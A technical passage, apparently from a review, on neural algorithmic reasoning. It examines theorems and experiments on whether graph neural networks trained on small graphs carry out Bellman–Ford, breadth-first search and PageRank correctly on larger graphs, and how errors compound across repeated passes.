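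A more general theorem covers every algorithm in the LOCAL model, provided that the degree, memory and message size are limited. LOCAL is a standard model of distributed computing in which nodes exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds and can compute anything between rounds. If a Turing machine needs τ steps for a node's computation in one round, the network needs τ + 4 iterations.

The number of networks the bound requires grows with the square of the number of training examples. For the Bellman–Ford case above, 6,019² is about 36 million, which must then be multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could therefore train actual ensembles only for message flooding. Large enough ensembles reached 100 per cent accuracy on all trees with seven nodes, using far fewer networks than the bound requires. For all four algorithms, they also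 ran the instructions with the kernel formula in place of trained networks. Every result was correct on 100 random graphs per algorithm, but these graphs had at most seven nodes.

### Do identifiers limit the size of the graph?

They do for three of the four algorithms. Each node needs its own identifier, and l bits can distinguish only 2ˡ − 1 nodes if zero is reserved. Ten bits are enough for 1,023 nodes and twenty for about a million. Going from ten to twenty bits roughly doubles the training set, from 6,019 to 11,969 examples for D = 3, so training for larger graphs is practical. But the change requires training a new ensemble, so no single ensemble covers Bellman–Ford on graphs of every size.

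This limit comes from how the algorithm is written here. Bellman–Ford can also update all nodes at once. Each node then only needs to distinguish its neighbours from one another, which the slot numbers already make possible. If edge weights are at most 100, a three-step distance is at most 300 and fits into nine bits, with codes to spare for "not yet reached". By the LOCAL theorem, an ensemble could therefore learn K-step distances for a fixed K on graphs with any number of nodes, as long as the degree and edge weights are bounded.

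The required number of networks would still grow with the logarithm of n, because the proof allows for a separate chance of failure at every node. This seems avoidable, since all nodes use the same ensemble and a fixed number of bits can take only finitely many values. If the ensemble is right for each of these values, it is right at every node of every graph. Counting the values instead of the nodes gives a bound on the number of networks that doesn't involve n and still grows only with the square of the number of training examples.

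The degree limit is harder to remove, because the number of slots grows with D². A road network with at most four roads at each junction is no problem, but Bellman–Ford with twenty bits would need almost 890 million instructions for a graph where one node has a thousand neighbours. Minimum aggregation handles such a node without extra parameters.

### Networks of finite width

Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove their theorems for infinitely wide networks. As the width grows, the outputs of finite networks approach the same distribution as those of infinitely wide ones, so some finite width should be enough for any fixed set of instructions. The theorems don't give a sufficient width, and the paper leaves the analysis of finite networks to future work.

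These proofs also do not fill the gap in the theorems of Nerem and colleagues and Wittig and colleagues, which concern minimum aggregation, example distances and a penalty on the weights. In the infinitely wide limit, the weights barely move from their random starting values, so almost none become zero, and far too many stay nonzero for the loss to serve as a certificate.

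## Experiments that train on small graphs and test on larger ones

Both worst-case theorems for Bellman–Ford come with experiments that train networks on small graphs and test them on larger ones, to see whether gradient descent reaches the low losses that the theorems assume.

### Two steps, with and without a penalty

Nerem and colleagues trained a network with two message-passing layers to carry out two Bellman–Ford steps. Its inner networks had 64 hidden units, and each node held eight numbers between the layers. The training set contained the 18 graphs from their theorem and eight more short paths. They trained one version to minimise the squared error plus the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and another to minimise the squared error alone.

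The training graphs had at most six nodes. The 200 test graphs were rings of three or four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and random graphs in which each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.5. The relative error on these test graphs was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

A better fit to the training data doesn't explain this gap. In a simpler test with one layer and one step, both versions reached a training error of 0.002 on small graphs, but their test errors on larger graphs were 0.00008 and 0.212. The constructed counterexamples show the same pattern.

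The team also tested the two-step networks on sparse random graphs, where nodes had five neighbours on average.

| Nodes per graph | Error with penalty | Error without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0202 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0242 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0183 |

The error hardly changes with graph size for either network, even though the one without the penalty learned a less accurate function. We would expect this of any two-layer network on sparse random graphs, because the part of the graph within two edges of a node looks much the same at every graph size. An error that stays steady as graphs grow is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the algorithm, and the level of the error is more informative.

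Nerem and colleagues then computed the loss used in the theorem, which counts nonzero weights. They report that this loss met the theorem's condition in all the larger configurations trained with the penalty. The condition keeps the guaranteed relative error, Nε, below 1/(2S). The inner networks here had one layer each, so S is 6, and the guarantee is a relative error below 8.3 per cent at every node of every graph that the theorem covers. Counting nonzero weights requires treating tiny weights as zero, so strictly the guarantee applies to the pruned network.

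Extra width seems to help training find the exact solution, even though that solution needs only one number per node. When each node held one number between the layers instead of eight, the error on the sparse graphs rose to between 0.017 and 0.018 with the penalty, and was about 0.030 without it.

### From 64 to 1,024 nodes

Wittig and colleagues trained two-layer networks with their layer-weighted penalty for 160,000 steps, from three random starting points. They tested the networks on three collections of graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes and random edge weights between 1 and 100. In the sparse collection, nodes had 6.4 neighbours on average. In the denser collection, each pair of nodes had an edge with probability 0.1. The mixed collection contained random graphs, graphs made of densely connected groups, complete graphs, stars and paths.

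Their score is the average over all nodes of

| output at v − d(v, K) | / ( d(v, K) + 1 ),

which has the same form as the bound in their theorem. On the mixed collection it was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. At a distance of 50, a score of 0.0033 corresponds to an error of 0.17.

They also compared three penalties on the mixed collection. The number after each ± is the spread over the three runs.

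| Penalty | 64 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-weighted absolute values | 0.0032 ± 0.0002 | 0.0033 ± 0.0002 |
| Ordinary absolute values | 0.0061 ± 0.0010 | 0.0056 ± 0.0009 |
| Squares | 0.0336 ± 0.0503 | 0.0369 ± 0.0557 |

With the penalty on squares, the spread is larger than the average. For three runs, this means that one of them went badly. One score near 0.09 and two near 0.005 would produce the figures for 64 nodes. The layer-weighted penalty gave roughly half the error of the ordinary sum of absolute values. However, all three penalties used the same η, and for the exact network the layer-weighted penalty is about twice the ordinary sum. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty and not from the layer weights.

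Removing the mark on the source raised the score at 64 nodes from 0.0032 to 0.84, as the impossibility result for unmarked networks would suggest. A score of 0.84 is a complete failure, since a network that outputs 0 everywhere scores 0.98 at a node at distance 50. The unmarked networks also failed on their training set, where the loss stayed at 28.5 instead of falling to about 2.

On Cora and Citeseer, citation graphs of roughly 3,000 scientific papers each, the scores were 0.0083 and 0.0080. These are more than twice the scores on synthetic graphs but still correspond to errors below 1 per cent. Three-layer neural networks trained on three steps scored 0.0075 on the mixed collection and 0.0155 on the denser random graphs, both at 64 nodes. Accuracy therefore fell with the additional step, though the networks still worked.

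### Nodes that two steps do not reach

Both groups' test scores include nodes that cannot be reached from the source in two edges or fewer. The correct output for these nodes is the placeholder β, which Wittig and colleagues set to 1,000. In a network with positive weights and no thresholds, the output at every such node is A₀·β, where A₀ is the product that multiplies starting values. The scores on hundreds of these nodes therefore measure only whether A₀ is close to 1.

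The expected share of these nodes follows from the edge probabilities.

| Test graphs | Nodes | Share not reached in two steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 6.4 neighbours on average | 64 | 48% | 0.0035 |
| Sparse, 6.4 neighbours on average | 1,024 | 95% | 0.0030 |
| Denser, edge probability 0.1 | 1,024 | under 0.1% | 0.0038 |

Unreached nodes make the sparse test somewhat easier, but they aren't the reason for the low scores. In the denser graphs with 1,024 nodes, two steps reach nearly every node, and the score is still only 0.0038.

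Nodes out of reach matter more in the sparse graphs of Nerem and colleagues, where they make up about 73 per cent of nodes in graphs of 100 nodes and 97 per cent in graphs of 1,000. This may be why the network without a penalty had an error of only about 0.02 on the sparse graphs, compared with 0.288 on the rings, complete graphs and dense random graphs, where two steps reach nearly every node. The comparison between 0.006 and 0.288 is therefore more demanding.

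The same effect probably explains why a network with too few layers scored better on larger graphs. Wittig and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict three Bellman–Ford steps. It failed, with a score of 1.54 on the mixed collection at 64 nodes, but the score improved to 0.57 at 1,024 nodes. A two-layer network gets no information from a source three edges away. If it outputs 1,000 for a node whose correct distance is 150, that node's score is 5.6. In the random graphs with edge probability 0.1, almost half the nodes are more than two edges from the source at 64 nodes, but hardly any are at 1,024, so fewer nodes in the larger graphs need the third step.

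### How the settings compare with the theorem

The experiments of Wittig and colleagues differ from their theorem in several ways. The comparison below is for two steps, two-layer inner networks and the smallest training set.

| | Required by the theorem | Used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty, η | At least 1.9 billion | 0.1 |
| Number in the training paths, x | At least 93 billion | 50 |
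| Numbers per message in the first layer | 1 | 16 |
| Training graphs | Three paths | Paths with x/2, x and 2x, and a graph with several routes to one node |

The theorem allows additional training examples, so the extra graphs don't violate its conditions, but the other three differences do. The variant for networks without thresholds would allow η = 0.1, but the trained networks had thresholds, even if training drove them towards zero, and their messages were too wide. The experiments come closest to two extensions that lack a full proof. These extensions use paths of two different weights to control the thresholds and a graph with several routes to control wide messages. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply at these settings, although a plot in the paper shades the losses for which it is supposed to guarantee extrapolation.

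The training nevertheless ended close to where the theory predicts. The exact Bellman–Ford network has a penalised loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, and the trained networks reached 2.054 on average, with a spread of 0.015. In the update networks, nearly all weights were close to zero and only single positive weights remained. The message networks looked similar. The largest weight was about 1.5, whereas the nonzero weights in the exact solution are all 1. This difference can be harmless. For example, raising the first message network's two input weights to 1.5 and lowering the next weight to ⅔ leaves the output unchanged and adds 0.033 to the loss, which would be more than half of the trained networks' average excess over 2.0.

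This is good evidence that gradient descent can find the Bellman–Ford solution for two steps. It also suggests that the enormous constants come from the method of proof and not from the problem itself. But a loss of 2.054 doesn't prove that the network generalises, because no theorem rules out a network with the same settings and loss but a large error on some untested graph. The test score can't rule this out either, since an average of 0.0033 over 1,024 nodes could come from a score of 3.4 at one node and a perfect output at all the others.

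### Thirty algorithms at four times the training size

Shortest paths are one of many tasks in the CLRS benchmark, also called CLRS-30, which covers thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. They include algorithms for sorting, string search, dynamic programming, geometry and graph problems. Networks train on inputs with at most 16 items and are tested on inputs with 64. The data also include each algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, which a network can learn to predict.

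For shortest paths in the benchmark, the network predicts which neighbour comes before each node on the route to that node, not the distance. The usual score is the percentage of these predictions that are correct.

The best average score in 2024 was about 83 per cent, and *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached 96.64 per cent. Its network stores a state for every pair of nodes, so it is not a message-passing network. It updates the pair (i, k) by combining the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every third node j, so the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

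FloydNet averages 99.92 per cent accuracy at the training size, but its accuracy on some algorithms drops a lot at 64 items.

| Algorithm | Task | Small inputs | 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickselect | Find the item with a given rank in a list | 99.97% | 80.33% |
| Optimal search tree | Arrange keys so that searches are short on average | 98.53% | 82.87% |
| Maximum subarray | Find the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 99.90% | 86.20% |
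| Strongly connected components | Group nodes that can reach each other along one-way edges | 100% | 90.07% |
| Bellman–Ford | Find shortest paths | 100% | 100% |

With the benchmark's fixed training set, the average score on inputs of 64 items was 90.13 per cent. An unlimited supply of new small examples raised it to 96.64 per cent, and raised the score on one string-search algorithm from 27 to 99 per cent. A fixed training set can leave gaps unrelated to input size, and these gaps evidently caused much of the error on larger inputs.

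*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reports an average of 97.20 per cent for a single network trained on all thirty tasks without hints. This network also stores a state for every pair. Half of its channels keep only the best candidate, or the number of candidates tied for best, instead of a weighted average of all of them. Choosing a variant for each task raised the average to 97.98 per cent, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. The choices registered in advance average 94.77 per cent.

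Several failures remain. Mohsenvand found that gradient descent does not discover the recurrence for the optimal search tree, and that string search needs a running count that one variant cannot store. For strongly connected components, the small training graphs rarely contained groups that can be entered at several nodes. The score rose from 90.0 to 97.1 per cent when the training set was extended with small graphs on which saved networks disagreed, so in this case the missing examples were small graphs.

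The official test is also shallow, because the longest correct route in each of its Bellman–Ford graphs has only four to seven edges. Mohsenvand tested four networks on chain-shaped graphs with 64 nodes, the official size, and they scored between 50.9 and 96.8 per cent. About 49 per cent of the nodes in these chain-shaped graphs can't be reached from the source, and the correct answer for each of them is a pointer to itself. If the weakest network got all of those right, it was correct on only about 4 per cent of the reachable nodes.

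### Graphs a hundred times larger

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) extended the CLRS benchmark to much larger graphs. A network can solve its six graph problems by passing messages along existing edges, which saves the memory needed to connect every pair of nodes. The training graphs are random graphs with at most 16 nodes. The test graphs have up to 1,600 nodes and include random graphs, small-world graphs, and Delaunay graphs, which are flat triangular meshes that tend to have long routes between nodes.

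The type of graph affected accuracy as much as the size did. The Pointer Graph Network (PGN), one of the three baseline networks, found 99.6 per cent of the correct pointers for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm on random graphs with 16 nodes. At 1,600 nodes it found 92.2 per cent on random graphs but only 51.0 per cent on Delaunay graphs. For depth-first search, which follows one route as far as possible before turning back, its accuracy on random graphs fell from 74.2 to 25.8 per cent.

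Depth-first search is still difficult for newer networks trained without hints. On random graphs with 160 nodes, Yu and colleagues report scores of 100 per cent for breadth-first search, 99.3 per cent for Dijkstra's algorithm and 60.6 per cent for depth-first search. A variant of Mohsenvand's network that only compares node positions, without using their numerical values, was right on every test graph with 64, 96 and 128 nodes. This variant needs as many rounds as the graph has nodes.

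Minder and colleagues also warn that accuracy per node can be misleading. A network may be right at almost every node and still make at least one mistake on nearly every large graph. On graphs with 1,600 nodes, 98.5 per cent accuracy means an average of 24 wrong answers per graph.

### Networks with a finite number of states

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, which appeared at ICML in 2025, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) report 100 per cent accuracy on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks, for both nodes and whole graphs, at every size up to 1,600 nodes, averaged over five runs. In the baseline scores they list, PGN got 98.5 per cent of nodes right in breadth-first search at 1,600 nodes, but no graph entirely right.

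Their network differs from an ordinary one in three ways:

- After every step, each node and each edge must be in one of a fixed, finite set of states.
- Each node receives exactly one message, from the neighbour with the highest attention score, so the number of neighbours cannot dilute it.
- Edge weights and distances stay outside the states. The network can use them only to choose between candidates, and can change them only through built-in operations such as keeping a number, adding one to it or passing it along an edge to be added there.

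In a shortest-path task, the network therefore only has to learn which numbers to add and when, not how to add them. Rounding to discrete states also keeps small errors from accumulating. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed the discrete states but kept the rest of the design, the network did no better than the baselines.

To support their claim that the trained network is correct on graphs of any size, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared its state transitions with the algorithm's, rather than relying on its perfect test scores. The number of cases is limited because a node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, which depends only on the states of the sender and the edge. With four node states and two edge states, for example, there would be 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cases, even in a graph with a million nodes. They also checked that attention always selects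 the candidate with the best number when the states are otherwise equal. If every case matches, the network follows the algorithm on every graph, so textbook proofs that the algorithm is correct also apply to the network.

The approach depends heavily on hints, which means people have to supply the correct state at every step of the algorithm during training. Without hints, even breadth-first search never reached a perfect score on the validation graphs. A network with k node states tended to use them to number the layers around the source, and it failed beyond distance k. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also give no guarantee that training always finds the right transitions. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) separates states from numbers in a similar way for sorting, and examines how much of an algorithm people must build into a network before it runs reliably.

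### A failure that the benchmark missed

Ordinary networks trained with hints can fail in the way the constructed counterexamples predict. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained a network on breadth-first search from 23 random starting points, using 6,000 graphs with at most 16 nodes. At each step, the network must mark the nodes the search has reached so far.

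All 23 networks were perfect on sparse mazes in which the farthest node was up to 403 edges away. But six of them failed on chains of fully connected groups, with 16 nodes per group and up to 1,024 nodes in total, even though they had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs. After some correct steps, they marked nodes long before the search reached those nodes.

The networks failed because their input included the number of neighbours of each node, which breadth-first search doesn't need. High values of this input gradually pushed the networks' internal state towards the wrong answer. This rarely shows up in small graphs, because searches that involve high values end quickly. For example, a node with 15 neighbours in a 16-node graph is joined to every other node, so any search in that graph ends within two steps. High values and many steps occur together only in graphs that are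 both dense and deep, and none of the SALSA-CLRS test sets has both properties. Either removing the input or adding 200 dense graphs to the training set eliminated every failure of this network.

Some of the benchmark's own networks, which do not have this input, also marked nodes too early from a fixed step onwards. One did so from step 18 on the Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes, the deepest in the benchmark. A test on shorter searches would have missed the problem.

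### What tests at finitely many sizes can prove

A wrong output disproves the claim that a network is correct on graphs of every size, but correct outputs support the claim only statistically, and only for graphs from the same source as the test graphs. If a network makes no mistakes on 200 random graphs, its failure rate on further graphs from that source is below 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound doesn't apply to larger graphs or other types of graph, as the networks that passed the maze test show. It also doesn't apply to a newly trained copy of the network. Even if all 23 training runs succeed, further runs could still fail up to 12 per cent of the time, at the same confidence level.

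A finite check can prove correctness at every size if a theorem reduces all graphs to the cases checked. In the work of Nerem and colleagues, those cases are the 18 training graphs. In a discrete network, they are the entries in the table of state transitions. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova note that ordinary test data can sometimes be enough. With only two node states and two edge states, a network can represent so few procedures for breadth-first search that any procedure with a perfect score on sufficiently varied graphs must be correct.

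Mohsenvand gave such a proof for networks trained only on final answers. The task was to decide from statements about parents whether one person is an ancestor of another, which is equivalent to finding a route in a graph. A language model read the sentences, and a small network, trained on at most 16 statements, combined them. The small network's trained weights amount to a finite table. Every case with the answer "no" maps onto a single small template with two kinds of people, the descendants of the first person and everyone else, so checking the template covers all such cases. For the answer "yes", a second finite check shows that the network can join two shorter chains of statements into a longer one, which covers chains of any length. With these checks, Mohsenvand proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task are correct for any number of statements, provided that the family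 relations contain no cycles and the language model reads each sentence correctly.

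## Repeating a learned block until the algorithm finishes

A network that has learned K Bellman–Ford steps can find routes with more than K edges if a program repeatedly feeds its outputs back in as new starting values. The network is then a block, and each run is a pass. T passes of a perfect block carry out T·K steps. On a chain of 1,001 nodes with the source at one end, the route to the far end has 1,000 edges, so a two-step block needs 500 passes.

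Each pass of a trained block starts with the errors left by the previous pass, so a guarantee for K steps doesn't determine how accurate the final distances are.

### How the error grows

For a single pass, the theorem of Wittig and colleagues allows an error of at most ε·(distance + 1) at every node. The distance here is what an exact block would compute from the same starting values. In terms of the output plus 1, the upper limit is

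output + 1 ≤ (1 + ε) · (distance + 1).

This extends to several passes because the exact Bellman–Ford step has two properties. First, raising some of the starting values can't lower any result, because each result is a minimum of sums. Second, the step can't magnify a relative error. If every starting value is at most 1 per cent too high, every result is at most 1 per cent too high, since the edge weights that the step adds are exact.

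Suppose that after some passes, output + 1 is at most c·(distance + 1) at every node, for some c of at least 1. If an exact block ran next, the same inequality would hold for its results, with the same c. The trained block adds its own error, which multiplies output + 1 by at most 1 + ε. So c grows by a factor of at most 1 + ε in each pass. If d is the correct distance after T passes, then

output ≤ (1 + ε)^T · d + (1 + ε)^T − 1.

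The same argument from below gives

output ≥ (1 − ε)^T · d − (1 − (1 − ε)^T).

With ε = 0.003, the error can reach about 0.9 per cent after three passes, but after 500 passes the output can be up to 4.47 times the true distance, an error of about 350 per cent. If all the edges in the 1,000-edge chain have weight 1, the output at the far end can be anywhere between 222 and 4,475. To keep the error at about 1 per cent after 500 passes, ε would have to be 0.00002, which is 150 times smaller. As long as the total error is small, it is roughly T·ε, so ε must be halved to keep the same error on a route twice as long.

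The counting theorem of Nerem and colleagues leads to the same growth without the added constant. In the earlier example with 18 training graphs, one pass had a relative error of at most 0.71 per cent. After 500 passes, the output could be anywhere from 3 per cent of the distance to 34 times the distance.

These bounds also require that each pass produces valid inputs for the next. The theorem of Wittig and colleagues covers all non-negative node values and edge weights. The network in the theorem ends with a ReLU, so no output is negative, and the edge weights never change. But in their experiments, they left out the ReLU after the last layer because it made training unstable. Without it, a block could output −0.01 at the source, which the theorem doesn't cover as an input. Replacing negative outputs with 0 before the next pass solves this and never increases the error, because no correct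 distance is negative.

### Many nodes or many steps

The number of passes depends on the number of edges in the shortest routes, which can be small even in a large graph. The table is for graphs whose edges all have the same weight, a block that computes two steps and an ε of 0.003.

| Graph and position of the source | Nodes | Edges to the farthest node | Passes | (1 + ε)^T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
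| Star, centre | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.003 |
| Balanced binary tree, root | 1,048,575 | 19 | 10 | 1.03 |
| Chain, one end | 1,001 | 1,000 | 500 | 4.47 |
| Square grid, corner | 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 999 | 19.9 |

The same block can be accurate to within 3 per cent on a tree with a million nodes but have no useful guarantee on a chain with a thousand nodes.

Edge weights also affect how many steps the algorithm needs. In a complete graph with 1,001 nodes, an edge joins every pair, so one step reaches every node. But if the edges along one chain through all the nodes have weight 1 and all other edges have weight 2,000, the shortest route from one end of the chain to the other still has 1,000 edges.

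### Which errors compound

The bounds treat all errors alike, but a two-step block that meets the conditions of the counting theorem can have errors only in the factors A₀, A₁ and A₂. A₁ and A₂ multiply edge weights, while A₀ multiplies the starting values, which come from the previous pass, so only errors in A₀ compound.

After 500 passes on the 1,000-edge chain, a block with A₀ = 1 and A₁ = A₂ = 1.003 outputs 1,003 at the far end. Its error is 0.3 per cent, the same as after one pass. If A₀ is 1.003 and the other two factors are exactly 1, the output is 2,314, because every later pass enlarges the early part of the route again. The error is largest when all the weight is at the beginning of the route. If the first edge has weight 1,000 and the other 999 have weight 0, the same block outputs 4,458, close to the upper bound.

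An A₀ below 1 causes a different problem, because it also shrinks the placeholder β. Suppose A₀ is 0.997 and β is 1,001, just above the total edge weight of the chain. After 500 passes, a node that has kept its placeholder holds 223. The far end of the chain therefore outputs about 223 instead of 1,000, close to the lower bound. With a much larger β, it outputs 518.

Extra passes increase the error when A₀ is too small. Each node can keep its own value, which the block multiplies by 0.997 in each pass, so even the value of a source's neighbour at distance 50 drops to about 11 after 500 passes. When A₀ is slightly above 1, that neighbour gets a new value of 50 from the source in every pass and stays correct. A block that underestimates should therefore stop as soon as it has found the routes.

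Dividing the network's last weight by A₀ corrects a pruned block of this type. A₀ is a product of a few known weights, so it is easy to calculate. The division sets A₀ to 1 and also divides A₁ and A₂ by the same factor. If A₀ was 1.003 and the others were 1, they become 0.997, and the output is 0.3 per cent too low after any number of passes. A network with thousands of nonzero weights and thresholds may have no single factor to correct.

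### Truncated PageRank

In some algorithms, each step shrinks the errors of earlier steps. Wittig and colleagues use PageRank as an example. In their version, a node's new score is

(1 − ξ) + ξ · (weighted average of its neighbours' scores),

where the damping factor ξ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two sets of scores on the same graph differ by at most 1 at every node. The averages then also differ by at most 1, and multiplying by ξ reduces this to ξ. After K steps the difference is at most ξ^K. With ξ = 0.85, 29 steps bring it down to 0.009, so stopping there gives an error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. A network with 29 layers is therefore deep enough for every graph, however long its routes.

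Errors in a learned step also matter less here. If the step adds an error of at most 0.003 at each node, the total error is at most 0.003/(1 − 0.85) = 0.02 after any number of passes. Bellman–Ford doesn't damp errors this way, so if every starting value, including the source's, is too high by 1, every result is too high by 1.

But the published example is too simple to illustrate this. Wittig and colleagues start every node at 1 and add the same constant to each. The average of ones is 1, and 0.15 + 0.85 × 1 = 1, so every score stays at 1 on every graph. The argument becomes useful when the constant differs between nodes, as in personalised PageRank, which favours chosen nodes.

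Standard PageRank also divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own number of edges, so it doesn't take an average. The absolute error at the centre of a star then grows with the number of leaves if the scores average 1 over the graph, although the error remains a small share of the total score.

### Tests with two and three passes

Nerem and colleagues ran their two-step block three times on the sparse random graphs from their single-pass test. The table gives the average relative error after these six steps.

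| Nodes | Trained with a penalty | Trained without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0022 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0029 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0951 |

After a single pass, the errors were about 0.0036 with the penalty and about 0.02 without it. Error therefore did not clearly accumulate in the penalised block, while it grew three- to fivefold in the other.

The figures for one pass and three passes partly measure different things. One pass runs two steps, which leave most nodes in these graphs at the placeholder, while three passes run six steps, which reach nearly all of them. This may explain why the penalised block scored better after three passes than after one on the graphs with 100 nodes, and why the other block got worse faster than its average error would suggest. At 1,000 nodes, the other block's error of 1.83 per cent would compound to 5.6 per cent over three passes, but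 the measured error was 9.5 per cent.

Wittig and colleagues ran their two-step block twice on graphs with 64 nodes. Its error rose from 0.0032 to 0.0040 on the mixed collection, and from 0.0034 to 0.0051 on random graphs with an edge probability of 0.1. Repeating the short block was still more accurate than training a longer one. The three-layer networks had roughly twice the error on the mixed collection and three times the error on the random graphs, even though they computed only three steps instead of four.

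Two or three passes are too few to predict what happens after hundreds. On a six-edge route with weights of 1, a block with A₀ = 1.003 and exact values for A₁ and A₂ outputs 6.018 after three passes, and so does a block with A₀ = 1 and A₁ = A₂ = 1.003. On the 1,000-edge chain, the first block outputs 2,314 and the second outputs 1,003. A test on long chains would distinguish them, and the chains would need no more than about a thousand nodes.

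### Rounding between passes

If all edge weights are whole numbers, so are all distances. A program can then round every output to the nearest whole number before the next pass. As long as each error is below ½, rounding removes it, so the next pass starts from exact values.

With ε = 0.003, the error limit ε·(d + 1) stays below ½ for distances up to 165, so rounding keeps the results exact after any number of passes if no distance along the way is larger. For exact results with distances up to 1,000, ε has to be below 0.0005. This is 25 times less strict than the 0.00002 needed for an error of 1 per cent without rounding. The placeholder β needs its own rule, because at β = 1,000 the error can be 3. The program can reset every output above the largest possible distance to β, provided β is large enough to leave a clear gap.

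Rounding also provides a reliable stopping rule. When a pass of exact Bellman–Ford steps changes no value, later passes won't either, so the program can stop. Without rounding, a block with A₀ = 0.997 lowers values in every pass, so this rule would never stop the program. Disregarding changes below 1 per cent would filter out this drift, but it would also filter out a real improvement of half a per cent.

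The method works when the weights are multiples of a fixed unit, such as prices in cents, although a finer unit requires a more accurate block. It doesn't work for arbitrary real-valued weights, because the lengths of two routes can be arbitrarily close.

The discrete-state networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova and the bit-based programs of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues already round after every step. In the bit-based programs, rounding keeps both the distances and the timing exact. One such program moves a single bit one position along a counter per iteration and starts a comparison when the bit reaches position l + D + 2, where l is the number of bits in each number and D is the maximum number of neighbours per node. With ten-bit numbers and at most three neighbours, that is position 15.

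### Learning when to stop

In *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to determine its own number of passes. After each pass, a small network takes a summary of all node values and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the computation has finished. The final output is a weighted average of the results of all passes. If the confidence is 0 for nine passes and then 0.9 twice, the tenth result gets a weight of 0.9 and the eleventh 0.09. The loop ends when the remaining weight is small enough. Since the weights vary smoothly with the confidences, gradient descent can train the block and the stopping rule together, without labels for when to stop.

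In a long computation, the confidence must stay extremely close to 0 until the end. If it is 0.001 in each of the first 1,000 passes, those passes receive 63 per cent of the total weight. The function that produces the confidence never reaches exactly 0, so Tang and colleagues make the confidence decay over time when they run the network on large graphs.

They also remove all thresholds from the block, so that its outputs scale with its inputs. They prove that the average error of such a network grows only in proportion to the scale of the inputs. This theorem covers larger input numbers but does not cover repeating the block for more passes.

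The training graphs had 4 to 33 nodes. The test graphs were lobster graphs, trees in which every node is within two edges of a central path, so they have long routes. On unweighted lobster graphs, the full network found the shortest paths in 100 per cent of cases at every size tested, up to 5,000 nodes. A version with 30 separate layers and no stopping rule found them in 58.3 per cent of cases at 100 nodes and 1.6 per cent at 5,000. These computations are much longer than the two or three passes in the tests of repeated Bellman–Ford blocks.

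Without the stopping rule, a network that reused one layer a fixed number of times, equal to the size of the largest graph in the dataset, succeeded in 91.7 per cent of cases at 1,000 nodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated during unnecessary passes. This would fit a Bellman–Ford block with A₀ below 1, whose values keep falling after it has found every route. Success fell to below 3 per cent when a different aggregation rule replaced the one modelled on Bellman–Ford, so repetition alone wasn't enough.

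The results for weighted graphs were less exact. On lobster graphs with 100 nodes, the full network had an average relative error of 2 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the version with 30 separate layers. Another test kept the graphs at training size but increased the edge weights. The full network's error rose from 1 per cent for weights between 0.5 and 1.5, the training range, to 8 per cent for weights between 8 and 24. The version without a stopping rule stayed at 3 per cent. The stopping rule caused the increase, because its confidence changes when all the distances become larger.

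### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same layers as often as the input requires. *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer, identifies three techniques that help such networks work on graphs much larger than those in training: skip connections, regularisation of the nodes' internal states, and messages that depend on both ends of an edge. A skip connection can carry a value forward unchanged, as a Bellman–Ford block does when A₀ is exactly 1. The evidence for these techniques is experimental. The accompanying code, *Recurrent GNNs for algorithm learning*, also runs the iterative network of Tang and colleagues for comparison.

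*Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2026) proves that suitable weights exist. It shows that a recurrent network with a single layer, sum aggregation and ReLUs can carry out any algorithm that message passing allows, using the same weights for graphs of every size. Each node has an indicator that switches to 1 when its computation has finished, and the node's value at that moment is its output.

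In the network that Rosenbluth and Grohe construct, extra passes don't change a node's result or indicator once the node has finished, though the theorem doesn't require this.

The theorem requires the number of nodes, n, as part of the input, and Rosenbluth and Grohe prove that networks of this type can compute less without it. Given n, a node can count n − 1 Bellman–Ford steps and then stop. The initial node labels must come from a finite set. The construction encodes each string of bits as a fraction with one base-4 digit per bit, so the node values may need more digits as the graph grows. Double precision holds only about 26 such digits.

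The theorem establishes which algorithms the network can represent, but it gives no training set or loss that would lead to the right weights. It also relies on plain sum aggregation, for which the covering argument of Wittig and colleagues fails unless the number of neighbours is bounded.
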